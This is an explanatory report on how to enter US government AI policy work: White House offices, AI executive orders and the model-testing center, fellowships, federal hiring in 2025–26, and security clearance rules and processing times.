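In 2019 Kalil said the initiative had led to $23 billion of investment. That overstates the effect, because agencies were already funding the field. If they had kept spending $270 million a year from 2001 to 2019, they would have spent about $5 billion, and their budgets might have grown even without the initiative. Some of the growth was also existing research under a new label. Agency representatives told the National Research Council that such research accounted for 25% to 30% of the $140 million increase in 2002. Still, the jump in 2001 closely followed the White House campaign, and the program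 has continued for a quarter of a century since Clinton left office. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* lists a request of $1.45 billion.

Kalil was also lucky. The government had a budget surplus, Clinton and Gore both liked technology, and the information technology industry was producing a third of the country's economic growth. Few people opposed nanotechnology, and the agencies, the universities and the president all stood to gain from more research money.

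Kalil thought something similar could work for AI safety research. If enough AI researchers asked the government to double its spending, listed the topics and gave the cost, they could have a real effect with the help of a champion inside government. They would not need every researcher to agree. Restricting what AI companies do would be much harder, because the companies would lose by it. Kalil conceded that the White House could not talk firms into acting against their shareholders' interests, and said this would take a law.

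### Ways in and lengths of stay

About 10% of White House staff are political appointees, and 80,000 Hours puts the number of such posts at roughly 225. The rest are officially nonpartisan, though all staff have to promote the administration's policies whatever they think of them. Most people arrive after years in Congress, an agency or a think tank.

| Route | Who can use it | Usual length of stay |
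|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | People the president's team chooses | Until the administration ends at the latest, and often much less |
| Career post | Applicants who win an open competition | No fixed limit |
| Loan from another agency, called a detail | Federal employees | Often a year or two |
| Temporary assignment from outside | Staff of universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits | Up to four years |
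| Fellowship | Depends on the program | Often a year or two |

Outside specialists often overlook temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets an agency borrow someone who has worked for an eligible organization for at least 90 days. A nonprofit qualifies if its charter mentions advising the government. The manager can choose a particular person without the usual open competition, which might draw 150 applicants and result in the manager hiring someone they didn't want. Kalil hired a number of his staff this way and thought few people knew about the law, so a candidate may have to bring it up.

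These assignments can be senior. Kalil said that a professor on loan from a university ran NSF's computer science division, with a budget of about $1 billion. Employees of for-profit companies aren't eligible, which is a drawback of 80,000 Hours' advice to prefer a company job. Someone at an AI company would have to move to a university or nonprofit first, or enter government by another route.

Many of the people Kalil recruited to OSTP had one-year appointments by default, and he tried to renew the ones he liked. OSTP grew from about 40 people to more than 100 during the Obama administration, and about 20 of them worked for him at a time. He thought fixed terms attracted technical people who would never consider a whole career in government, and made them more willing to take risks. But they may also leave too early. Nearly four years passed between the first nanotechnology meetings and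 the start of the 2001 budget year, so someone on a one-year appointment would have seen only part of the process.

### Crises, departures and reversals

White House staff have little time for distant problems. Kalil felt lucky to work on science because he occasionally had time to think about what to do next, while colleagues at the NSC had to deal with whatever was happening in Bosnia that day. Even in science policy, "long-term" meant about 20 years. The NSC is therefore a difficult place for someone worried about advanced AI to develop new ideas, though it may be an excellent place to use them in an emergency.

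A crisis can also help people who have a plan ready. When the government was preparing an emergency funding request for Ebola, Kalil added money for DARPA research on a faster alternative to developing a new vaccine for each disease. He thought the research might help with Ebola. He was almost certain that, if it worked, it would improve the response to later outbreaks, perhaps even of engineered viruses.

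The departure of political appointees does more lasting damage. Kalil asked his staff to imagine that all the president's appointees had just left, and to consider what would happen to their projects the next day. Nanotechnology work survived such departures because civil servants like Roco believed in it, but energy and climate policies often did not, because the next president told agencies to reverse them.

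Executive orders are especially vulnerable to reversal. President Biden's main AI order, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results, and it gave NIST, OMB and many other offices work to do. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting requirement after officials had spent months writing the order and more than a year carrying it out. In 2019, Kalil had explained the remedy, which is to put a policy into law. He had persuaded Congress to do this for agencies' power to award research prizes, and they went on to use it more than 800 times.

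Some of the work survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST soon after Biden signed the order. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI and kept it testing models, so the government already had a center that tested advanced models when Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. In that order, he asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most powerful models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

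Crediting the staff behind the 2023 order with this change in position would be too generous, because rapid progress in AI may have forced any administration to take an interest. Biden's reporting rules were also mandatory, while Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes Trump's framework as voluntary. The staff's technical skills survived the change of president much better than the legal reporting requirement did.

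### Which offices matter most in 2026

OSTP and the NSC appeared in nearly all the early recommendations. Both are still on 80,000 Hours' November 2025 list of the best White House offices for AI policy, along with OMB. The list now also includes the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work, and the Office of the Vice President.

Events have supported the choice of the White House Office. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, as chief of staff, directed the administration's AI policy for eight months and coordinated the departments and agencies involved. After a series of staff changes, the White House had to find other people to do this work. A specialist who had spent those months winning Wiles's trust would have had remarkable access for a while, but might then have had to start again.

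The administration has since tried a more formal arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi 2026) reports that a new task force has to reconcile bitterly divided groups in the Cabinet. The NSC process exists to settle disputes between departments, so the need for a separate group suggests that the NSC does not control AI policy as a whole. The NSC probably matters more for military and intelligence uses. In June Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

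OSTP looks less central than its place in the early advice suggests. It still has work to do on AI, and as of August 2026 it had not delivered a plan it owed (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). But a plan has an effect only if agencies act on it, and Kalil's warning about reports applies here. OMB's position has changed least, because every new program still needs money. NSF grants may produce valuable research, but they will have little effect on decisions due in the next year or two.

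The early advisers' clearest omission was NIST. Matheny and Brundage didn't name it in 2017, nor did Todd in 2021. It appears only in 80,000 Hours' 2023 revision. Testing advanced models has since become one of the government's main AI activities, and the work requires technical staff who understand how models fail. For someone with those skills and no ties to the president's party, the Commerce Department's testing center is probably a better choice than OSTP.

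The center is no longer so far from politics, though. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may get their findings to powerful people faster. It could also put pressure on staff whose results are inconvenient for an administration that says, on the website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, that it is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Outsiders would have trouble detecting such pressure. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

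## Getting in through degrees, fellowships and contracting

Few people can go straight from college to a job at OSTP or the Commerce Department's testing center. The table lists seven ways to start, in the order 80,000 Hours ranked them in the July 2023 revision of its article.

| Rank | Route | Who can use it | Cost and length | What it can lead to | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy or machine-learning job at a leading AI company | People with a strong technical or policy record | Paid, no fixed length | A government job later | Open |
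| 2 | Fellowship with a government placement | Mostly people with an advanced degree or several years' experience | Paid, usually one or two years | A permanent policy job | Some open, some closed |
| 3 | Postgraduate work on AI policy questions | Graduates | Tuition, usually a year or more | Fellowships and think tanks | Open |
| 4 | Think tank | Strong researchers and writers | Paid, and junior posts can be short | Congress or the executive branch | Open |
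| 5 | Congress | Students and graduates | Internships, then modestly paid jobs | Committee staff, then the executive branch | Open |
| 6 | Elite law, policy or machine-learning degree, then a federal job | People who can get into a top program | Tuition, with three years for law and one or two for a master's | A higher starting grade | Degrees open, federal hiring restricted |
| 7 | SETA contractor | People with technical training | Paid, no fixed length | Sometimes a program manager's job | Probably open, but agencies are under pressure to cut contractors |

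People would not necessarily take these steps in this order. Many fellowships require an advanced degree, so a new college graduate may need to go to graduate school first. 80,000 Hours also called the ranking highly uncertain and said it depended on the applicant's background and the job.

### The AAAS fellowships

The most established route for scientists is the Science and Technology Policy Fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Brundage suggested it in 2017 to people with recent doctorates. According to 80,000 Hours' *American with a science PhD?*, applicants must be US citizens with a doctorate in a scientific, technical or social-science subject. Engineers with a master's degree and three years in industry also qualify.

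AAAS accepts nearly 300 fellows a year, and almost all of them work in the executive branch. When 80,000 Hours wrote its article, fellows received $80,000 to $105,000 for the year, plus health insurance and travel money. Applicants write a policy memo, present it in a video interview and then meet possible host offices in Washington. They don't learn where they will work until the end of this process, so someone hoping for an AI office may end up working in a different one.

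The fellowship often gives scientists a more senior role than they could otherwise get. It does not come with a job afterward, although some fellows stay for a second year. A year away may also make it harder to return to university research.

80,000 Hours' main success story was Jessica Tuchman Mathews, one of the first fellows in 1973, who became a director at the National Security Council within four years of finishing her doctorate. She spent her fellowship with Congressman Mo Udall, who then ran for president and recommended her to Jimmy Carter, so the campaign may have helped her at least as much as the fellowship did.

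AAAS reports that 40% to 50% of fellows stay in policy work in the year after the fellowship, though not always in the federal government. With 300 fellows, that is 120 to 150 people a year across all fields of science policy.

The fellowships are still running. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists the staff responsible for 2026–27 placements at agencies including Defense, Energy, State, NIST and NSF. Finding a permanent job afterward may now be harder. Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counts 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. Offices that lost their experts may welcome a scientist for a year but have no permanent job to offer.

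### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows

The Presidential Management Fellowship was for people who had recently earned an advanced degree, such as one in law or policy. President Carter created it in 1977 as an internship program. Fellows spent two years in an agency, with at least 80 hours of formal training a year and four to six months in a different role. Those who met the requirements could then move into a permanent job, whereas AAAS fellows have to find one themselves.

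The Presidential Management Fellows program has closed. On 19 February 2025, President Trump told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to end it, in the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025). OPM canceled the announcement of that year's finalists, and hundreds of existing fellows lost their jobs or went on administrative leave (Fortune, 2025). Fewer than 650 remained when the program's rules lapsed on 11 August, according to OPM's *Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025). Fellows who had served more than a year had until 31 December to move into permanent jobs, and the others had until 1 July 2026 at the latest.

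OPM argued that agencies could recruit the same people through other programs, and it expected the closure to save about $1.8 million a year, a small amount for a program that placed a few hundred people annually. According to the Office of Senator Kim's *PMF Bill One Pager* (2025), which supports a bill to restore the program, many fellows became high-ranking officials. A competitive program would have attracted some future leaders anyway, but this one also gave them a quick way into government from any field.

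Career guides have been slow to update. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours still listed the Presidential Management Fellowship as a way into the White House, along with the Presidential Innovation Fellowship, which brings experienced technologists into agencies, usually for a year. Appearing on the same list is weak evidence that the Innovation Fellowship is recruiting, so candidates should check for an open application round before planning around it. The White House Fellows program, which Brundage also suggested, took applications in spring 2026, according to FedManager's *OPM Launches Hiring Push for Certain Workers as Agencies Continue Workforce Streamlining*.

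### Open Philanthropy's fellowship and Horizon

The AAAS fellowship covers science policy in general. Open Philanthropy wanted fellows who shared its concern with the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and it took applications until 15 September 2021.

Fellows could join an executive-branch office, a congressional office or a think tank. Most needed several years of professional experience, but think tanks also took junior fellows who had just finished a bachelor's or master's degree. Junior fellows initially served six months and everyone else 12. They could double their term if Open Philanthropy and the host agreed.

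Open Philanthropy cared more about applicants' fit for policy work than about what they knew. It reasoned that teaching people how congressional committees work was easier than changing their personalities or making them better communicators. It also encouraged people without much AI experience to apply, because people in Washington define technical expertise loosely. Someone from a health technology company, for example, could present that work as relevant to AI. Selecting people this way probably suited a job full of meetings and memos, but it risked sending people to advise on systems they didn't understand well.

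Applicants had to propose, in one essay, a specific measure on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the government should pursue immediately. In his review, published two months after the deadline, Todd told newcomers not to push for specific proposals. The essay tested applicants' judgment and did not commit them to campaigning for the idea, but like Kalil's hiring, it rewarded people who had thought about what they wanted government to do.

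The program also prepared people for the job search. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* describes the second round, in which applicants for think tanks and the executive branch trained part-time for ten weeks and then had two months to find a host. Congressional applicants trained full-time in Washington for three weeks and then had three more weeks to find an office. The standard stipend was $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for other fellows, plus $15,000 a year for health care and up to $3,000 for moving.

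Open Philanthropy did not sponsor visas. Permanent residents could apply, but executive-branch offices were reluctant to take non-citizens, who struggle to get a security clearance. Congressional offices could take permanent residents, although some preferred citizens. Think tanks were the easiest option and could also take some foreign students in their first year after graduation.

All 15 finalists in the first round found a host. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for this 2022 cohort, or about $191,000 per fellow, including some grants to hosts and the cost of running the program. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits rather than into government. Two went to the Senate and only three to the executive branch, one each at the Pentagon's policy office, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the Department of Health and Human Services.

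Open Philanthropy no longer runs the fellowship and now offers individual grants to people changing careers. The closest replacement is the Horizon Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours added to its recommendations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs it, places fellows in government offices and think tanks and publishes policy career guides online.

Horizon's connections have attracted criticism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon fellows have at times worked on policy that affects the goals of effective altruists, many of whom support restricting chip exports to China. This is a fair concern, because a private group that places staff in government may gain influence that the public can't easily see, and Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen fellows who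 shared its priorities. But outside fellowships are common in Washington, and the host office decides whom to accept and what work to give them. Fellows also take on some of the movement's reputation, and 80,000 Hours warned that one person's mistakes in government could harm others from a small community such as effective altruism.

### Degrees and elite credentials

80,000 Hours favored three kinds of degree:

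- a law degree from Yale or Harvard, or possibly another of the top six law schools
- a master's in security studies, public policy or international relations from one of the top six policy schools
- a master's in machine learning from a top-ten computer science department

Brundage thought studying law helped people see which legal tools could influence AI, while political science and public policy explained how institutions behave. He noted that security specialists were underrepresented in AI policy and that few policy people had a strong technical background. The JAIC later had plenty of applicants for policy jobs but few for technical ones, which suggests that machine-learning degrees were scarcer than policy degrees, at least at the Pentagon.

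Someone who could otherwise earn $70,000 a year gives up $210,000 in income during a three-year law degree, before paying any tuition. More recently, 80,000 Hours has preferred short master's programs for readers who expect important AI decisions soon, and choosing a shorter program also saves money.

The advice emphasized famous universities because, according to 80,000 Hours, people in Washington constantly have to make quick judgments about strangers and rely on conventional credentials to do it. Graduates of a few elite courses are heavily overrepresented at the top of government, though this may be partly because elite universities admit people who are already able, ambitious and often well connected. Open Philanthropy asked junior fellows for a degree mainly because host organizations valued one, but it offered to ask hosts whether they would make an exception for a promising applicant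 without one.

### Congress, think tanks and contractors

80,000 Hours generally preferred a job in Congress to a graduate-entry job in a federal agency, because it expected people to learn more and make better connections in Congress. A typical path begins with an internship during or after a master's degree, followed by a job with one member of Congress and then a job on a committee's staff. Committee staff write more of the legislation, so their jobs are harder to get.

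Almost all congressional jobs are partisan. A Democratic staffer can gain excellent experience but is unlikely to move into an appointed post under a Republican president. Someone who wants to be able to work for either party's administration may do better at a think tank, where junior staff can publish, meet officials and become known for a subject. 80,000 Hours described these think tank jobs as very competitive.

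More places of this kind now deal directly with advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduced fellows whose subjects include how the government should evaluate the most capable models. GovAI, which did some of the earliest research on AI governance, has a US policy program.

Research contractors such as RAND are another option. According to 80,000 Hours, many people who spend their careers in government work for one of these organizations at some point.

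### Federal hiring in 2025 and 2026

Anyone moving from these jobs into an agency faces a smaller government. Government Executive (2026) reported that the federal workforce shrank by 12.3% between September 2024 and February 2026. Agencies can dismiss new employees more easily during a probationary period, and the administration fired thousands of them in early 2025. A year later, the administration wanted more young recruits, and OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Rogelberg (2026) that close to half the workforce was within ten years of retirement age.

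Agencies still can't hire freely. ExecutiveGov reported that they had to limit new hires until their staffing plans were approved. A committee of senior officials must also approve hiring at each agency, and OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (2025) tells these committees to use their own judgment instead of routinely agreeing with managers. The order exempts national-security posts, so creating a job should be easier at the Pentagon than at NSF.

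*Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (Kupor, 2026) set targets for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. At least 33% of outside hires should be early in their careers, and at least 60% of those in the regular competitive service should come from lists of candidates that agencies share. Every outside hire must pass a proper skills assessment, which may make a degree from a famous university count for less. Kupor also told agencies to put new jobs outside Washington where they can, and people who take those jobs will have fewer chances to meet AI policymakers.

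The largest new program is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. It had placed about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026, half its goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Only about 60 had started by June. If agencies keep adding nearly 90 people a month, the average since then, the program will reach its goal of 1,000 around May 2027.

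Tech Force has branches for particular agencies, including the Pentagon's War Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). The older US Digital Corps, another fellowship for young technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Students can also apply for a CyberAI scholarship, which pays for their education in return for at least one year of government service for each year funded.

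Passing the screening for one of these programs doesn't guarantee a job. OPM has listed 3,529 qualified candidates available for agencies to hire, 1,829 of them in technology. Competition for junior posts can also be fierce. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026).

These programs mainly recruit people to build and secure computer systems, so a software engineer at a benefits agency may not get any closer to AI policy. They are more promising for someone who wants to test AI models. A two-year term may also end before a participant finds a permanent post. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster path to one (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

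### The warning against entry-level jobs

80,000 Hours advised against entry-level jobs in the executive branch because rising from them is very difficult. It said a law degree or relevant master's would let people start at a more senior level. On its current page, it still warns against low-level civil service jobs as a first step.

Under the government's grading rules, a master's degree may not put someone ahead of a classmate who starts work straight after college. A bachelor's degree usually qualifies someone for grade 5, or grade 7 with a strong academic record. A master's qualifies them for grade 9 and a doctorate for grade 11. Professional jobs normally skip grades 6, 8 and 10, so a college graduate who starts at grade 5 and is promoted every year reaches grade 9 in two years. A classmate who spends those years getting a master's starts at the same grade with less money. A graduate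 who can start at grade 7 reaches grade 9 a year sooner.

Promotions are not automatic, and many junior jobs lead only to a certain grade, after which the employee has to compete for a different job. The work may also have nothing to do with policy, and a policy office will probably prefer an outsider with a relevant degree to an insider who has spent five years processing applications.

The ages of senior officials also give the warning some support. The 1996 averages for the Senior Executive Service (SES) imply that its members entered government at about 29, several years after college, although the figures don't cover what they did in between.

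The warning is therefore sound for someone who can get into a strong graduate program or a congressional office. It is much weaker for a technical graduate with an offer from an office that works on AI, because they can leave to get another degree later.

### The warning against joining the military

80,000 Hours gave similar reasons against joining the military as a way into AI policy. Recruits have many ranks to climb and many competitors, and at first they spend all their time on unrelated work. It thought the route was a stronger option for graduates of elite academies such as West Point and for officers already at the rank of O-3 (captain in the Army). It also considered existing military experience valuable for national-security jobs.

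Officers on loan from the military services made up most of the JAIC's first staff, and generals ran it for most of its existence. Because the services lent it people who were already officers, someone who enlisted at 18 when the JAIC opened in 2018 would have had little chance of working on AI policy there before it closed in 2022.

Veterans get preference for many federal civilian jobs, and this can make a real difference. In August 2026 Pete Waterman, who directs a federal program for approving cloud services, wrote that veterans' preference had made it difficult to hire through Tech Force. FedScoop reported that Waterman was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post. The preference helps people who have already served, but it hardly justifies several years of unrelated military service for someone whose only aim is AI policy.

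### Two applicants

Suppose two US citizens start looking for work in December 2026, one with a new bachelor's degree and the other with a new science doctorate. Both want a policy job at grade 13, a common level for an experienced analyst. The estimates below assume that federal hiring takes six months, neither has to wait for a clearance, and each promotion comes after one year.

| Applicant and route | Steps | First policy work | Time to grade 13 |
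|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's, directly into an agency | Start at grade 7, then four promotions | 6 months, if the job involves policy | 4.5 years |
| Bachelor's, through Congress | One year in a congressional office, a two-year master's, a federal job at grade 9, then three promotions | Within a few months | 6.5 years |
| Doctorate, directly into an agency | Start at grade 11, then two promotions | 6 months, if the job involves policy | 2.5 years |
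| Doctorate, through AAAS | Apply by November 2027, start in about September 2028, spend a year as a fellow, move to a job at grade 12, then one promotion | 21 months | Just under 4 years |

Going directly into an agency looks fastest for both applicants, but the estimates for that route are the least reliable. If the college graduate's promotions stall for two years, the direct route takes as long as the one through Congress. The scientist may be hired at grade 11 to review grants or run experiments and have trouble moving into policy. The AAAS fellowship takes longer because the scientist has just missed the annual 1 November deadline, but it leads to a policy office.

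The AAAS route is faster only for someone who already has a doctorate. If the doctorate took six years, the scientist would reach grade 13 almost ten years after college, more than three years later than the graduate who went through Congress.

Before 2025, the college graduate could have gone from a master's degree to the Presidential Management Fellowship and then possibly to a permanent job. Now the graduate has to compete for an ordinary vacancy or an outside fellowship. If the most important decisions about AI come in the next two or three years, Congress is probably the graduate's best choice, since members elected in November 2026 take office in January 2027 and need staff. The scientist should apply now to think tanks and the Commerce Department's testing center, with the next round of AAAS fellowships as a fallback.

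## Getting and keeping a security clearance

The timelines for the graduate and the scientist did not include any wait for a security clearance. Many of the jobs the advisers recommended require one, especially at the NSC, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. Much of the work at NSF and NIST involves no classified information, so people who can't get or don't want a clearance still have some choice of employer.

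### What a clearance is worth

The main benefit of a security clearance is access to classified information. An official without one can't read intelligence about China's AI laboratories and has to leave the room when colleagues discuss it. If the NSC bases a decision about AI on such intelligence, only cleared staff can question the evidence.

A clearance also makes its holder quicker to hire. In spring 2026, it took up to two days to approve a cleared person's move to another Pentagon job at the same level or lower, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting across the government. First-time applicants at the level that includes Top Secret waited 148 days on average early that year, not counting the slowest 10% of cases. A one-year fellow who waited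 that long for access would lose about 40% of the year. Someone filling an urgent vacancy therefore has good reason to prefer a candidate who already has a clearance.

The benefit to a person's reputation is smaller. A clearance shows a new colleague that investigators found no serious problem, but about four million Americans have one, and it is not evidence of good judgment about AI.

People can't get a clearance before they look for a job, because an agency has to sponsor them for a post that requires one, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a RAND guide. Passing the investigation only makes them eligible for access to classified information. To see a particular document, they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. For example, an export-control analyst with a Top Secret clearance can't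 read intelligence on engineered viruses unless the analyst's work requires it.

### Clearance levels

The three levels correspond to the harm that a leak could reasonably cause:

- **Confidential:** damage to national security
- **Secret:** serious damage
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is mostly material that could reveal how the government gathers intelligence. It is not a fourth clearance level. Agencies divide it into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval for each compartment. Job advertisements often combine the two requirements as "TS/SCI".

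### From job offer to decision

The process starts with a conditional job offer, which the agency can withdraw if the applicant fails the vetting. The applicant then fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire that covers ten years of addresses, jobs and education. It also asks about foreign travel, close foreign contacts and illegal drug use over the past seven years. The government expects applicants to answer in their own words, without using AI.

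Investigators sent back 2.9% of applications in spring 2026 for problems such as missing fingerprints, and fixing each one took an average of 12.5 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report FY2026 Quarter 3* (2026). A simpler form is supposed to replace the SF-86 for everyone by September 2027. Officials had barely begun using it by June 2026, so most people applying at the end of 2026 will still get the SF-86.

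The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting start work after a preliminary check, before the full process ends, although only about half of agencies supplied data for the estimate. In spring 2026 this check took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts, the category that includes Top Secret. Starting work does not give new employees access to classified documents, so a policy official without an interim clearance may spend months on whatever unclassified work the office can find.

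The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the investigations and makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Investigators check records, talk to people who know the applicant and usually interview the applicant. They don't decide whether to grant the clearance, so applicants can't pass or fail the interview, but they can use it to explain or correct an answer on the form.

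DCSA has begun using AI for some of this work. In June 2026 the agency said that AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official said the AI makes "little tiny decisions" that people then review. Investigations for high-risk posts still took an average of 82 days that spring, so the claim can't apply to the whole process.

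Most agencies don't use a polygraph, but the CIA, the National Security Agency and some others do. Under the official rules, an agency can't refuse someone a clearance just because an examiner thinks the machine detected a lie. The agency also needs significant information about the person, which applicants sometimes supply themselves during the test.

Finally, a trained official called an adjudicator reviews the file. Someone who is turned down normally receives written reasons and can reply and appeal within the agency. Employees of defense contractors can get a hearing before an administrative judge. An appeal board then considers whether the judge ignored something important or reached a conclusion the evidence can't support, according to a 2022 Department of Defense appeal decision. Courts rarely help, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody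 has a right to a clearance.

### The whole-person test

Adjudicators in every agency apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Security Executive Agent is the director of national intelligence, who sets the rules for clearances. The 13 guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and preference for a foreign country
- personal conduct, sexual behavior and criminal conduct
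- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Few problems lead to automatic refusal. Adjudicators consider the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether it could recur or expose them to blackmail. But one serious problem can be enough for refusal, and adjudicators must resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security, so in practice applicants have to show that they are an acceptable risk.

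Some of the less obvious rules matter to people who come from AI companies or research groups. Releasing an employer's proprietary information or using a drug in a foreign country where it is legal can count against an applicant. Sharing a home may be a concern if a housemate creates a risk of foreign pressure. The guideline on outside activities covers unpaid work for a domestic organization that publishes on defense or "protected technology". An official who wants to keep advising an AI think tank would have to ask the security office first.

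### How the career advice compares with the rules

80,000 Hours said a clearance could be harder to get for people who had used recreational drugs in the past five years, held dual citizenship, or had many close friends who were foreign citizens, particularly from hostile countries. It also recommended keeping records of addresses and foreign travel for the past ten years. This wording can be traced back only to the July 2023 revision of its article. The advice is broadly right, but it leaves out distinctions that could change what a reader does.

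**Drugs.** Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and it allows no waiver. This includes marijuana, even in states that have legalized it. For past use, adjudicators consider how often and how recently it happened and whether the person intends to do it again, but the guidelines set no five-year limit. The five-year figure could mislead someone who last used drugs six years ago, who still has to report it because the SF-86 asks about the past seven years.

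On 21 December 2021 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, sent agencies new guidance on marijuana. Government Executive's *Marijuana Use ‘Remains Relevant, But Not Determinative’ for Security Clearances* (2022) reported that changes in state and local laws had prompted the memo. Past recreational use could still count against applicants but would not automatically disqualify them. Haines also encouraged agencies to tell applicants to stop using marijuana by the time they signed the SF-86. Someone who had stopped two years earlier therefore had a better chance than the five-year warning might suggest.

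Some employers are stricter about past drug use. According to an undated Harvard Law School guide, the CIA requires applicants to have gone 12 months without using any illegal drug, and the FBI requires three years without marijuana and ten without other drugs. The FBI has since cut its marijuana period to one year, so applicants should check the current rule. The guide also reports that the US Attorney's office in Colorado refused a student a clearance for having tried marijuana once.

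**Dual citizenship.** Neither holding a second citizenship nor using its rights is disqualifying in itself. Adjudicators look for concealment or a conflict with American interests. Some agencies used to make dual citizens give up their foreign passports, but the government-wide rules have not required this since 2017. Applying for a new citizenship can raise concerns, so an American with an Irish grandparent may want to consider this before claiming an Irish passport for convenience.

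Walsh and colleagues, who wrote RAND's guide for the government, say there is no blacklist of countries, while Harvard Law School warns that dual citizenship with a country such as Iran can make approval virtually impossible. Both may be right, because an agency can judge each case separately and still refuse nearly everyone with ties to a particular country. Harvard's warning is probably the better guide to the worst cases, because its advisers hear from students who have been stuck in the process.

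The number of foreign friends an applicant has matters less than who they are. Adjudicators consider whether a foreign government could use a friendship to influence the applicant, and they take the friend's country into account. The SF-86 asks about foreign citizens with whom the applicant has close or continuing contact and a bond of "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". Much of the early research on AI policy took place at Oxford, so an American from that circle might have a long list. A dozen British friends would probably cause less trouble than one close friend with ties to the Chinese government. Friends who have become US citizens don't belong on the list.

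**Non-citizens.** The ordinary rules require US citizenship for a clearance, so Open Philanthropy's warning that non-citizens struggle to get one was too mild. An agency can occasionally give a foreign expert limited access, but this exception is too rare to plan a career around. Naturalized citizens are eligible. A permanent resident normally has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, or three if married to a citizen, which could take a new arrival past the dates in many current AI forecasts.

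80,000 Hours recommended finding someone who could confirm each address from the past ten years, but the SF-86 form requires this only for the last three. The form also requires seven years of foreign travel history, not ten. The extra records take little effort to keep and may help if an investigator has questions.

The advice's most important omissions are money and mental health. Unpaid taxes and neglected debts can lead to a denial, but debts that someone is repaying responsibly are usually acceptable. Under the guidelines, adjudicators may not count counseling alone against an applicant. Harvard Law School says that questions about treatment may slow an application, but a possible delay is a poor reason to avoid a therapist.

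### Processing times from 2018 to 2026

The wait was exceptionally long when the early advice came out. DCSA and its predecessor cut pending investigations from 725,000 in April 2018 to 248,000 by December 2019, according to an official *CAP Goal Action Plan*. The 2019 figure in the table comes from Government Executive's *Security Clearance Backlog Drops By Nearly 40%* (2019), the 2020 figures from ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance News Update* (2020), and the 2021 figures from Federal News Network's *OMB sees 2022 as ‘most significant year’ for security clearance reform*. The rest are from the Performance Accountability Council, whose moderate-risk and high-risk categories include other posts as well as Secret and Top Secret clearances. All the figures in the table cover the whole process and leave out the slowest 10% of cases.

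| Period | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | No figure | 356 days |
| Spring 2020 | 65 days | 119 days |
| July–September 2021 | 79 days | 176 days |
| July–September 2025 | 109 days | 220 days |
| January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| April–June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |

Waits fell sharply by 2020, grew again, and then improved in 2026. That broad pattern is clear enough, but small differences mean little because the sources may not cover exactly the same agencies. In February 2026, GAO reported that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance had lengthened from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The government's current goals are 75 days for high-risk posts and 40 for moderate-risk ones.

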